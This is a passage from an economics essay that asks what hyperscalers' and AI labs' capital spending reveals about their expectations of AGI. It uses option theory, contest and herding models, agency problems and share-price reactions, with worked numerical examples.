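| $20 billion | $12.3 billion | $8 billion | $20.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $12.3 billion | $18 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Nothing | $12.3 billion | $28 billion | $40.3 billion |

If the campus loses about two-thirds of its guaranteed value, Meta's supposedly flexible lease is as binding as a conventional ten-year lease at the same rent, which would cost about $31 billion. Meta can leave cheaply if its own AI products fail while other companies still want data centers. If demand collapses across the industry, few other tenants will want the campus, and leaving will be expensive when Meta most wants to go. The disclosed terms of Anthropic's SpaceX contract include a 90-day exit and no comparable guarantee.

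The lease is therefore decent evidence that Meta doesn't expect an industry-wide collapse by 2033. Meta's accounts also support this, because they record no liability for the guarantee. Meta judges a payment "not probable", but in US accounting that means only that it isn't likely, so the risk could still be substantial. The lease is much weaker evidence about AGI. Meta would value the right to renew if it expected AGI in 2030, but also if it expected ordinary growth and wasn't sure how much of that growth it would win.

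The campus's resale value is in dispute. Meta keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet because it concluded that it doesn't control the venture. Its auditor, EY, listed that judgement as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult parts of an audit. Deep Quarry and McKenna caution in *Beyond the hype* that the label doesn't mean the accounting is wrong. They also describe criticism from Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal, who doubted that a campus designed around Meta's needs could easily serve another tenant. If Weil is right, the lower rows of the table are more likely, and signing the lease took more confidence than a four-year term suggests.

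Meta is using the same structure again in El Paso with the investment firm BlackRock. Meta describes a four-year lease with four options to extend and a guarantee of about $13 billion. It has also agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, an obligation that shrinks if the supplier can sell the capacity to someone else. Meta evidently values flexibility enough to keep negotiating for it, which a company certain of its needs would have little reason to do.

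### Why companies often don't wait

Companies are rushing to build despite the value of waiting, partly because data centers take a long time to build. In "Investment Lags" (1996), the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that long construction times weaken the case for waiting and can even reverse it, so that greater uncertainty makes a firm start sooner. A firm that waits for good news will miss the first years of a boom, while one that starts early can still abandon the project if the news is bad.

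Suppose a company can put up an $11 billion building now, this time with no resale value, and decide in two years whether to add $27 billion of chips. The finished data center is equally likely to be worth $60 billion or $20 billion. In the good case the company buys the chips and gains $33 billion, and in the bad case it leaves the building empty, so starting now is worth 33/2 − 11, or $5.5 billion. If the possible values are $80 billion and zero instead, the average is still $40 billion, but starting now is worth 53/2 − 11, or $15.5 billion. The company has a much stronger reason to start building because it is less sure about demand, even though it is no more optimistic on average.

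Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt US data center one year late reduces its lifetime value by $543 million, or about 5.5%. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but a delay mostly postpones that income. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site costs about $3.8 billion. A company choosing between committing all of that now and waiting a year should therefore wait if it sees more than about a one-in-seven chance that what it learns during the year would save it from wasting the whole sum. The cost of delay justifies starting on the power and the building and leaving the chips until later, but it doesn't alone justify committing everything at once in a very uncertain market.

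Competitors are another reason not to wait. An option to build next year is worth little if a rival takes the site, the power or the customers first. Steven Grenadier's "Option Exercise Games" (2002) found that competition can destroy most of the value of waiting, so that firms invest almost as soon as they expect to break even. For the $10 billion data center, this would lower the required probability of AGI from 66% back towards 20%. An outsider who thinks the company could safely have waited will therefore infer a much stronger belief in AGI from the same data center than one who thinks it was racing rivals.

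### Stages that are not options

Splitting a project into stages doesn't by itself create an option, as Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned in a 2004 paper on business strategy. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, condenses their test into three conditions: the firm must have a credible right to continue, a limit on its losses, and a real decision to make later. Hyperion meets all three because Meta has a contractual right to renew, a maximum exposure of about $46 billion, and a decision due in 2033.

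Spending on research into larger AI models is harder to interpret, because no result forces developers to stop. If a model disappoints, they can always argue that the next one needs more compute or better data. A company in that position is making one long commitment, even if it describes each round of spending as a small experiment. Its early payments then show either more confidence than the 3.3% example suggests or a failure to plan for stopping.

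Tewari's own model concerns businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. A business can deploy it fully now, wait a year, or run a pilot, which costs less and lets staff learn to use AI but earns nothing while it runs. Suppose full deployment costs 20 and today's AI would earn the business 10 a year. Next year's AI is equally likely to be no better or five times as good, but a system installed today would capture only a quarter of any improvement. The pilot costs 2 and makes the business 20% better at using AI. Counting only this year and next, with no discounting, the choices compare as follows.

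| | Value today | Value if next year's AI is better by 1 in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 5 | 7.5 |
| Wait | 15 | 20 |
| Run a pilot | 18 | 26 |

The last column measures improvement in multiples of today's AI capability, so next year's AI would be either two or six times as good. Better prospects raise the value of all three choices, but they help deploying now the least. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The pilot beats waiting whenever the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. The model leaves out competition, so it probably overstates how long a business can safely wait.

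The same reasoning applies to the companies that build data centers. A chip bought today doesn't improve when the next one comes out, whereas land and power can serve several generations of chips. A company that expects rapid progress in hardware therefore has a reason to secure sites early and buy chips late. If it reports modest chip purchases this year, it may be more optimistic about AI than a competitor that is already filling its buildings with chips.

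## Do companies spend because they believe, or because their rivals are spending?

Competition affects when a company builds, because one that waits may lose customers, sites and chips to its rivals. It can also affect how much the company builds. If a few companies would divide a very large prize, each has reason to outspend the others even if it doubts that the prize will ever exist. Executives may also assume that a rival with a bigger budget knows something they don't, and copy its spending. In both cases, a budget implies less belief in AGI than the same budget would from a company with no competitors.

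### Long odds and large prizes

Suppose a company can spend *C* for a probability *p* of winning a prize worth *V*. On average it receives *pV*, so the spending is worthwhile when *pV* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*V*. This ratio is the break-even probability, which was 20% for the $10 billion data center that earned $50 billion if AGI arrived.

The break-even probability falls as the payoff from AGI grows. To break even, a company that spends $200 billion needs a 20% chance of AGI if AGI would be worth $1 trillion to it, but only a 1% chance if it would be worth $20 trillion.

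The company also has to win the prize once it exists. If its chance of winning is *q*, the break-even probability rises to *C*/(*qV*). With a one-in-five chance of winning, the company needs a 5% chance of AGI to break even on the $20 trillion prize and a 100% chance to break even on the $1 trillion prize.

### A raffle with five buyers

A company's chance of winning depends partly on what its rivals spend. Gordon Tullock's "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980) introduced a standard model of this, which works like a raffle. Each firm buys as many one-dollar tickets as it likes, and one ticket wins. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *X* has an expected profit of

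*pV* × *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*.

The firm keeps buying tickets until the last dollar just breaks even, which happens when *pV* × *X*/(*x* + *X*)² = 1. If *n* identical firms all spend the same amount, *X* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the solution is

*x* = *pV* × (*n* − 1)/*n*².

With five firms and a guaranteed prize of 1,000, each firm spends 1,000 × 4/25, or 160, and together they spend 800. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth 200 on average, so it expects a profit of 40. If the prize is instead 5,000 but has only a 20% chance of existing, its expected value, *pV*, is still 1,000, so each firm still spends 160. An observer who knew the rules and saw every budget could work out *pV*, but not *p*.

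The number of firms also matters. In every row of this table, *pV* is 1,000.

| Number of firms | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

More competition raises total spending from almost nothing to 900, even though no one becomes more optimistic about the prize. Higher total spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are more confident.

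The model can also be used to calculate a firm's *pV* from its spending. If all the firms together spend *T*, a firm that spends *x* must have a *pV* of *T*²/(*T* − *x*). By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five hyperscalers' capex from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including $700 billion for Amazon and $198 billion for Oracle. If all of this were spending in a Tullock contest, *pV* would be about $3.4 trillion for Amazon and $2.7 trillion for Oracle. Small differences in *pV* lead to large differences in spending in this model, so Amazon spends 3.5 times as much as Oracle even though its *pV* is only 29% higher.

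A *pV* of $3 trillion could mean near-certainty about $3 trillion of future cloud profits, or a 10% chance of AGI worth $30 trillion. The $3 trillion is itself only illustrative. Unlike a losing raffle ticket, a company's data centers still have value if it loses the AI race. If companies could recover half of what they spent, the same budgets would imply half the *pV*. The implied *pV* would be above $3 trillion if research talent mattered more than money.

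### Getting there first and defending what they have

In a research race, the firm that finishes first may win even if another spends more. "Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D" (1980), by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, showed that competition in such races can make firms do research faster than is best for society. Suppose an invention will be worth $100 billion a year and two firms are about to finish it a month apart. If the slower firm speeds up enough to win, society gets the invention slightly sooner, which is worth less than $10 billion. But the firm gains the whole patent, so it might pay hundreds of billions for a month's lead. An outsider could wrongly take that spending as a sign that the invention was extraordinarily valuable or certain.

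Established companies may also outspend newcomers because they have existing profits to lose, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly" (1982) explains. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but each company would earn 30 if a rival entered. The newcomer would pay up to 30 to enter, and the monopolist would pay up to 70 to keep it out. The monopolist would spend more even if both had the same view of the technology.

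Fear of falling behind rivals could justify a large budget for a hyperscaler without any belief in AGI. Suppose its existing business is worth $2 trillion, and falling behind in AI would raise the chance of losing that business by ten percentage points. Avoiding that risk would be worth $200 billion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, a June 2026 assessment of whether AI is a financial bubble, describes cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, because companies that don't invest may lose corporate customers and partnerships with AI labs. Such spending can be sensible even if it only preserves a company's position and brings in no additional cash.

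Executives have made this argument. On an earnings call in 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". According to Sherwood News, he was answering a Barclays analyst who had asked whether AI might soon be overbuilt. In a longer version of the quotation, in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*, he adds that the infrastructure has a long life and would be widely useful to Alphabet even if the company turned out to have overinvested, which is reasoning that doesn't require AGI.

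Pichai's argument also doesn't establish how much to spend, because it supports very different amounts equally well. Alphabet's capex was $13 billion in the quarter he was discussing, as the NZ Herald reported, and $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win* (Lake, 2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk if superintelligence was possible, as Fortune (2025) reported. Suppose being too slow would cost Meta $1.8 trillion. Risking $200 billion is then worthwhile if the chance of superintelligence is above 200/(200 + 1,800), or 10%. Zuckerberg may think the chance is much higher, but his argument would also work for someone who thought superintelligence was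 unlikely.

### When everyone invests and nobody gains

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the hyperscalers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two companies compete for customers worth 100. Holding back costs 10 and investing heavily costs 30. If both do the same, they split the customers evenly. If only one invests heavily, it wins customers worth 80. The table shows one company's profit.

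| | Rival holds back | Rival invests heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 40 | 10 |
| Company invests heavily | 50 | 20 |

The company earns 10 more by investing heavily, whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest heavily and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had held back. Neither needs an opinion about AGI to make this choice, since they are competing for existing customers.

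Goswami concludes that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, because falling behind threatens its existence while overinvesting costs only money. This is too strong as a general rule. In the example, investing heavily wins customers worth 30, so it stops being the better choice once it costs over 30 more than holding back. If it cost 45 in total, both companies would hold back. Rivalry can explain high spending only if the companies think what they are competing for is valuable, and the more they spend, the more valuable they must think it is.

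A company may spend heavily on AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Rivalry and belief can also drive spending together. Amodei, who expects AGI soon, said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things", according to Kiplinger. Knowing that Anthropic is racing its rivals therefore isn't enough to conclude that its executives doubt AGI.

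### How much of the investment comes from the race?

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) tries to measure the effect of competition. This working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, models the AI boom as a contest over time for a few dominant positions. In the model, each firm considers what it would gain by investing more but not what its rivals would lose, so together the firms invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

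Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model with company accounts and disclosed deals between firms. In a conservative baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. It rises to about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic, because lower prices then attract fewer new customers and new capacity mostly takes business from rivals.

If companies invest 1.5 to three times the efficient level, a third to two-thirds of their investment is excess. If the same proportions applied to the roughly $800 billion that the five hyperscalers will spend in 2026, between $270 billion and $530 billion of it would be excess. This wide range comes from a calibrated model rather than a comparison of companies with and without rivals.

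The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses a model of the same kind to compare total AI capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The more the sector spends, the lower its net surplus, which is revenue minus capex and debt payments. The surplus can turn negative if AI proves half as productive and some of the financing unwinds. Rungcharoenkitkul also finds that debt and circular financing make a bust more likely.

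Companies could understand all of this and still invest, because a firm that cuts its budget gives up its chance of winning while most of the benefit goes to its rivals. In the raffle with ten firms, each expects a profit even though together they spend 90% of the prize.

### What would a company with no rivals do?

In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn proposed a thought experiment that removes competition but keeps belief. He asked readers how fast they would build if they knew for certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet and they controlled the only AI company in the world.

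Cahn's answer was "You would take your time". The company would wait for some AI revenue, see how well liquid cooling worked, and put power plants and data centers in the best locations. It wouldn't commit to several years of capex at once, because new models and chips might need different buildings. Someone who expected rapid progress would worry even more about building too early. Cahn therefore thought that the debate over capex was about speed, and that a strong belief in AI wasn't enough to explain the rush.

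His explanation was competition among Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a cloud market then worth $250 billion a year. When one spends more, the others have a reason to follow, and a company that doesn't secure land, power and workers may lose them to a rival. He also suggested that overbuilding could be a rational defence, because it limits the competition to companies that can survive large write-offs.

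The thought experiment shows that certainty about a technology doesn't imply haste, but its conclusion depends on what the company expects AI to do. The internet took decades to change the economy, so its sole owner could have waited a year without losing much. A company that expected AGI to replace most office work, or to speed up its own research, would lose far more by waiting. Patel, who said he would buy $5 trillion of compute if he had real geniuses to run on it, would presumably want to buy it even without competitors.

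Uncertainty aside, a company without rivals might also build slowly to keep compute scarce and charge more for it. The difference between its budget and today's spending would then partly reflect monopoly pricing, so it would overstate how much of today's spending is waste.

Unmet demand from current customers is another reason to build. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said in October 2026 that the company was still "capacity constrained", according to Lake. Even a company without rivals would probably expand if customers were waiting. Porat also called it illogical to think that a company with so much demand couldn't earn a return. But demand doesn't guarantee a return, because a company competing for market share may attract customers by selling compute for less than its full cost.

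### How many companies will share the profits?

The raffle gives the same result whether one firm wins the whole prize or the firms share it in proportion to their spending, because a one-in-five chance of 1,000 is worth the same on average as a guaranteed 200. Contest models can therefore apply outside the winner-take-all markets they are often associated with. The result depends on how strongly spending affects each firm's share and how much profit there is to share.

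In the February interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI would probably have three or perhaps four leading companies, as cloud computing does, because entering the market takes so much money and expertise that few companies can attempt it. He also thought that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do, which would help their makers stay profitable. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, also compares the industry to cloud computing and predicts that several companies may succeed, but only if they can sustain massive investment.

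In such a market, a company has a strong reason to spend enough to stay among the leaders, but less reason to fear finishing second. If three or four of six or seven serious competitors survive, it is an exaggeration to claim that any company that falls behind will be destroyed.

Other analysts doubt that the leaders will earn much. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI models are becoming a commodity as their capabilities level off and rivals catch up with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They expect competition to shift to the businesses that build AI into other companies' work. In October the Jefferies strategist Chris Wood predicted "massive capital destruction" in the US as cheaper Chinese models take market share, according to Lake.

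The evidence from 2026 is against the strongest version of this view. Capabilities have not levelled off, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Customers who saw models as interchangeable would have had little reason to pay for one of the more expensive ones. But Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so its growth doesn't show that the leaders can keep much of the value they create.

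If price competition cut the prize in the raffle from 1,000 to 300, each of the five firms would spend 48 instead of 160. A company that still spends 160 must expect either that profits will survive competition or that it will profit whichever models win. The hyperscalers have good reason to expect to profit whichever models win, because they can rent their data centers to any developer. Amazon earns money from Anthropic's success, and could also earn it from customers who run open-weight models on its chips.

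The winner-take-most argument applies best to the labs, because they have little to fall back on if they lose. But the hyperscalers do most of the capital spending, and many of them would survive if another company won. Defending existing businesses and serving waiting customers explain their spending better than a race to build AGI first.

### Copying what others seem to know

Companies may also follow each other because they are unsure what to do. Two 1992 papers showed how this can happen even if everyone is rational: Abhijit Banerjee's "A Simple Model of Herd Behavior" and "A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades" by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because others' choices seem to outweigh it.

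Suppose AI investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Companies decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private piece of evidence that is right two times out of three. They can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. A company that finds the case for and against investing evenly balanced follows its own evidence.

1. The first company has favourable evidence and invests.
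2. The second also has favourable evidence and invests. If its evidence had been unfavourable, it would have cancelled out the first company's, and the second company would have held back.
3. The third has unfavourable evidence. It can tell that the first two had favourable evidence, and two favourable pieces outweigh one unfavourable piece, so it invests anyway.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, which would have invested regardless. It is in the same position and also invests, as does every later company.

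After five investments, the probability that AI is a good investment is 80%, because only the first two decisions depended on private evidence. An observer who thought all five companies had found favourable evidence would put it at 97%. If many companies take part, there is a one-in-five chance that they all settle on the wrong choice, even though their combined evidence would almost certainly have pointed to the right one.

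AI companies resemble this model in that they publish their budgets every quarter but keep their research and forecasts private. However, they choose how much to spend, which reveals more about their evidence than a yes or no would. They can also change their minds each quarter and learn from their own customers. A cascade is fragile, because later companies know it rests on little evidence and will abandon it after modest bad news. The hyperscalers have kept raising their budgets for almost three years while customers' orders came in, so a pure cascade is an unlikely explanation.

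### Failing in company

Executives may also copy each other to protect their reputations. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's "Herd Behavior and Investment" (1990), able managers tend to receive the same information, while less able managers receive random noise, so a manager who makes the same choice as the others looks able. If the choice turns out badly, the managers can share the blame.

Suppose an executive who invests along with everyone else gains 1 point of reputation if the AI boom succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails. An executive who holds back alone gains 2 points if the boom fails but loses 5 if it succeeds. Investing is then better for the executive's reputation whenever the chance of success is above one in three. If shareholders need a 50% chance to break even, an executive who thinks the chance is 40% will invest against their interests.

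This should make it safe to match rivals' spending, but investors have sometimes punished companies for doing so. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its capex forecast for the year to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell more than 6% the next day, according to Lake. An executive who cared only about investors' approval that week would have spent less. Reputational herding is more plausible if executives care most about how they will look in ten years, when missing AI might be harder to excuse than overpaying for it.

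### Do companies really copy each other's investment?

The hyperscalers sell to the same customers, buy from the same chipmakers and read the same research, so they would probably raise their budgets at the same time even if they couldn't see each other's. Simultaneous increases therefore don't prove imitation. In a 1993 paper, Manski called the difficulty of separating imitation from shared circumstances the "reflection problem".

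In "Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?" (2021), Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard tried to separate the influence of rivals' investment from the effects of shared market conditions. They looked for changes in rivals' investment that came from knowledge spreading between nearby firms. Companies invested more when their rivals did. The effect was stronger in concentrated markets and for smaller firms with less precise information, which suggests that managers partly use rivals' investment as a source of information.

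Those results don't establish how much AI companies imitate each other. The effect should be stronger in cloud computing because the market is highly concentrated, but the hyperscalers are also very large and know a great deal about demand, which should reduce it. A smaller cloud company with little research of its own is more likely to follow the leaders.

### Five companies, little more than one opinion

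Whether companies copy each other or rely on the same evidence, their judgements are less informative together than they seem. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out by how much in "Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources" (1985). If *n* judgements are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, they carry as much weight as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

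independent judgements. For five companies and a correlation of 0.75, this comes to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.75), or 1.25. Adding more companies barely helps. A hundred of them would carry the weight of only 1.33 independent judgements.

In the earlier example, an observer gave short timelines a 30% probability, and one company's spending had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose the observer now wants to know whether the industry as a whole expects AGI soon. Spending by one company would raise the probability to 39%, and spending by five independent companies would raise it to 76%. If the five companies' spending had a correlation of 0.75, the probability would rise to only 42%. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it would have to be low for the number of companies to matter much.

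### A company that breaks ranks

When nearly every company is investing in AI, an observer can learn much more from one that isn't. Suppose that 99% of companies that expect AGI soon would invest, and so would 90% of those that don't. If the observer starts with a 30% probability that a company expects AGI soon, seeing it invest would raise that to only 32%, because the likelihood ratio is 99/90, or 1.1. Seeing it stay out would lower the probability to 4%, because the ratio is 1/10.

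The same is true in the cascade. After two companies have invested, the odds that AI is a good investment are 4 to 1. A company that still holds back must have evidence against investing that is stronger than 4 to 1, or some other reason. Likewise, a company that kept building while all its rivals cut spending would show unusual confidence.

Companies that spend little on AI often have reasons other than doubt about AGI. Apple spent only about $13 billion on capex in its 2025 financial year, less than a fifth of what Meta spent in 2025, and agreed in January 2026 to base its AI models on Google's. This could reflect doubts about AGI, but Apple has no large cloud business to defend, and it may think that buying AI will be cheaper than building it. A hyperscaler cutting its budget while it had plenty of cash and customers waiting would be much stronger evidence of doubt.

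A company might also slow down to influence its rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which one firm's credible commitment to slower, safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In the raffle, by contrast, if one of the five firms cuts its spending from 160 to 80, the other four raise theirs to about 174, because each ticket now has a better chance of winning.

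If a large hyperscaler stopped competing in AI, its rivals' reaction would help to show why they had been spending. Those that had been fighting for market share would probably try to take its customers, while those that had been relying on its judgement would start to doubt their own plans and cut their budgets.

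## Whose beliefs does the spending show, and are they overconfident?

A large AI budget needs the support of several people who may disagree about AI. The chief executive proposes it, the board approves it, and shareholders elect the directors and provide much of the money. An outside director may approve the budget only because the chief executive has been right before, and a pension fund may own Amazon shares only because it owns shares in every large company. The spending is therefore direct evidence only about whoever had the power to decide, and that person may have been acting in their own interest.

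### An executive who shares the gains but not the losses

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The shareholders (the principals) rely on an executive (the agent) whose interests differ from theirs and whose work they can't fully observe.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 20% chance of paying 400. Shareholders get back 80 on average, so they lose 20. The executive in charge receives 1% of any profit and bears none of the losses. The executive gets 3 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 0.6 on average, and so approves it.

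Shareholders would want a chance of success above 25%, but this executive would approve the project at 2%. An outsider who assumed the company was acting for its shareholders would greatly overestimate the executive's confidence. If the executive also bore 1% of the losses, the project would be worth 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, to them, and they would turn it down. Companies pay executives in shares partly for this reason. Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, restore some of the imbalance because they gain value when the shares rise but their value can't fall below zero.

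The board could stop the project if it knew the chance of success was only 20%. But directors usually depend on the executive for that estimate, and the executive gains by telling them 30%.

### More cash than good projects

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that this conflict is worst in companies with more cash than good projects. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value, whereas accountants usually subtract all capital spending, good or bad. Shareholders would like this cash, but managers have reasons to keep it. They can use it to grow the company, which gives them more power and usually higher pay, and creates senior jobs for their staff. They also don't have to persuade outside investors when they spend the company's own cash.

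Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, which brought oil companies enormous cash. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity, but companies kept exploring and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought an office-equipment maker. Jensen cited estimates that each dollar spent on finding and developing oil produced only 60 to 90 cents of value.

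Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. The theory fits the start of the AI boom better than the present, because the hyperscalers had cash to spare then. Now they have customers waiting for capacity, which the oil companies lacked, and three of them are spending more than their operations bring in. Jensen expected less waste at fast-growing companies that regularly have to raise money, because investors then get to judge their plans. However, negative free cash flow in the accounting sense doesn't show that the earlier spending was wise, since a company that had wasted all its spare cash would also have none left.

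### Founders whom shareholders can't outvote

Investors can refuse to buy new shares, but at some AI companies they can't replace the people in charge. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares. According to *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), he can use them to raise cash, buy companies or recruit AI researchers without diluting his control.

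The new shares aren't clear evidence that Zuckerberg expects AI to need vast amounts of new money. Rijo (2026) thinks Meta does need it, in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. But Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, found in a company filing that Meta could already have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Zuckerberg also has a personal motive, because he could sell non-voting shares to pay a possible California wealth-tax bill of about $12 billion without losing control.

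Unlike the executive in the example, Zuckerberg bears a share of any loss. If Meta wasted $200 billion, his 13% share would be $26 billion. But he could still approve projects that other shareholders wouldn't want. In the example, a founder with 13% of the company would bear 2.6 of the expected loss of 20, and the other shareholders would bear 17.4. The founder would approve the project if building superintelligence were personally worth more than 2.6 to them. Meta's budget is therefore fairly good evidence of what Zuckerberg believes or wants, but weak evidence of what Meta's other shareholders believe.

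Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Pichai can spend against other shareholders' wishes if Page and Brin agree, so Alphabet's budget shows that the founders at least tolerate his plans.

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. New share sales can't dilute that vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares, so their investments give them no vote on Anthropic's budget. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most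 of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because together with employees they can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's founders may also care about more than profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders own about 240 million shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company in total, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they do, they will bear only about 2% of any loss. So Anthropic could spend heavily because its founders think it should be among the leaders when AGI arrives, even if they don't expect shareholders to do especially well.

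Founder control doesn't necessarily lead to waste. US technology companies that have gone public with several share classes since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. This may only mean that the founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control. Founder control can't be the main explanation for the AI boom, since Amazon has the largest budget and no special voting shares.

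### The quiet life

Managers can also invest too little. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's "Enjoying the Quiet Life?" (2003) studied companies in US states that had made hostile takeovers harder. With less reason to fear a takeover, managers closed fewer old plants but also built fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. They seemed to care more about avoiding difficult decisions than about running a larger company.

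A manager like this would take on a huge construction programme only if its prospects were unusually good. The table shows the minimum probability of success at which different people would approve the project that costs 100 and might pay 400.

| Who decides | Approves if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | 25% |
| An executive who receives 1% of gains and bears no losses | 0% |
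| The same executive, if failure would also do 0.5 of damage to their career | 14% |
| An executive who bears 1% of both gains and losses | 25% |
| The same executive, if the project also costs them 0.5 in effort and stress | 37.5% |
| A founder with 13% of gains and losses, to whom the project itself is worth 2.6 | 20% |

Concern for their reputation can also lead executives to invest, as when they copy rivals so as not to fail alone. An observer who doesn't know a manager's motives therefore can't tell whether 25% is too high or too low an estimate of the manager's belief. Either doubt about AGI or a manager's preference for a quiet life could explain why a company stays out of the AI race.

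### What share prices show

Share prices are better evidence than capex of what shareholders think. When a company announces a larger budget, its share price should rise if investors expect the extra spending to earn more than it costs, and fall if they expect it to earn less. Share prices of the oil companies Jensen studied fell when the companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, whereas those of industrial companies usually rose when they announced more investment.

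Share prices have both risen and fallen after companies raised their AI budgets. In October 2025 Meta's shares fell 11% after it raised its capex forecast, while Alphabet's rose after it did the same. Three months later Meta said it might nearly double its capex in 2026, and its shares rose 10%, helped by a strong sales forecast.

Alphabet's shares fell 6% after it raised its spending forecast in July 2026, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%. Microsoft's shares rose 15% a few days later. ARPU's *The Moving Finish Line of AI CapEx* attributes the difference to cash. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow had turned negative, while Microsoft's was still positive and its investment plans had hardly changed. In *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, Moadel (2026) reports that Meta's shares were down 3% before the market opened in October, despite better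 earnings than analysts had expected. The headline attributes the fall to spending, but Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that the results also included billions of dollars in settlements.

A fall in the share price needn't mean that investors doubt AI. Suppose a company announces an extra $10 billion of spending. One investor thinks AI will transform the economy, but expects competition to let the company earn back only $7 billion, and so values the company at $3 billion less. Another expects it to earn back $12 billion, and values it at $2 billion more. Both might expect AGI in 2029 but disagree about how much of the benefit the company will keep, or whether it is paying too much for chips.

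Share prices also respond only to surprises. If investors already expected a $200 billion budget, announcing it wouldn't move the price, however wasteful they thought it was. Alphabet's 6% fall erased far more market value than the company had added to that year's spending forecast, so investors must have revised their view of later years too, or of how profitable its cloud business would be.

### Chief executives who kept their options

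An executive with the right incentives and full control may still be wrong. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005), Malmendier and Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives managed their own money. Most of a chief executive's wealth and career prospects depend on the company, so once their stock options are worth a lot, a cautious executive should exercise them, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. One who keeps the options for years is probably convinced that the share price will keep rising.

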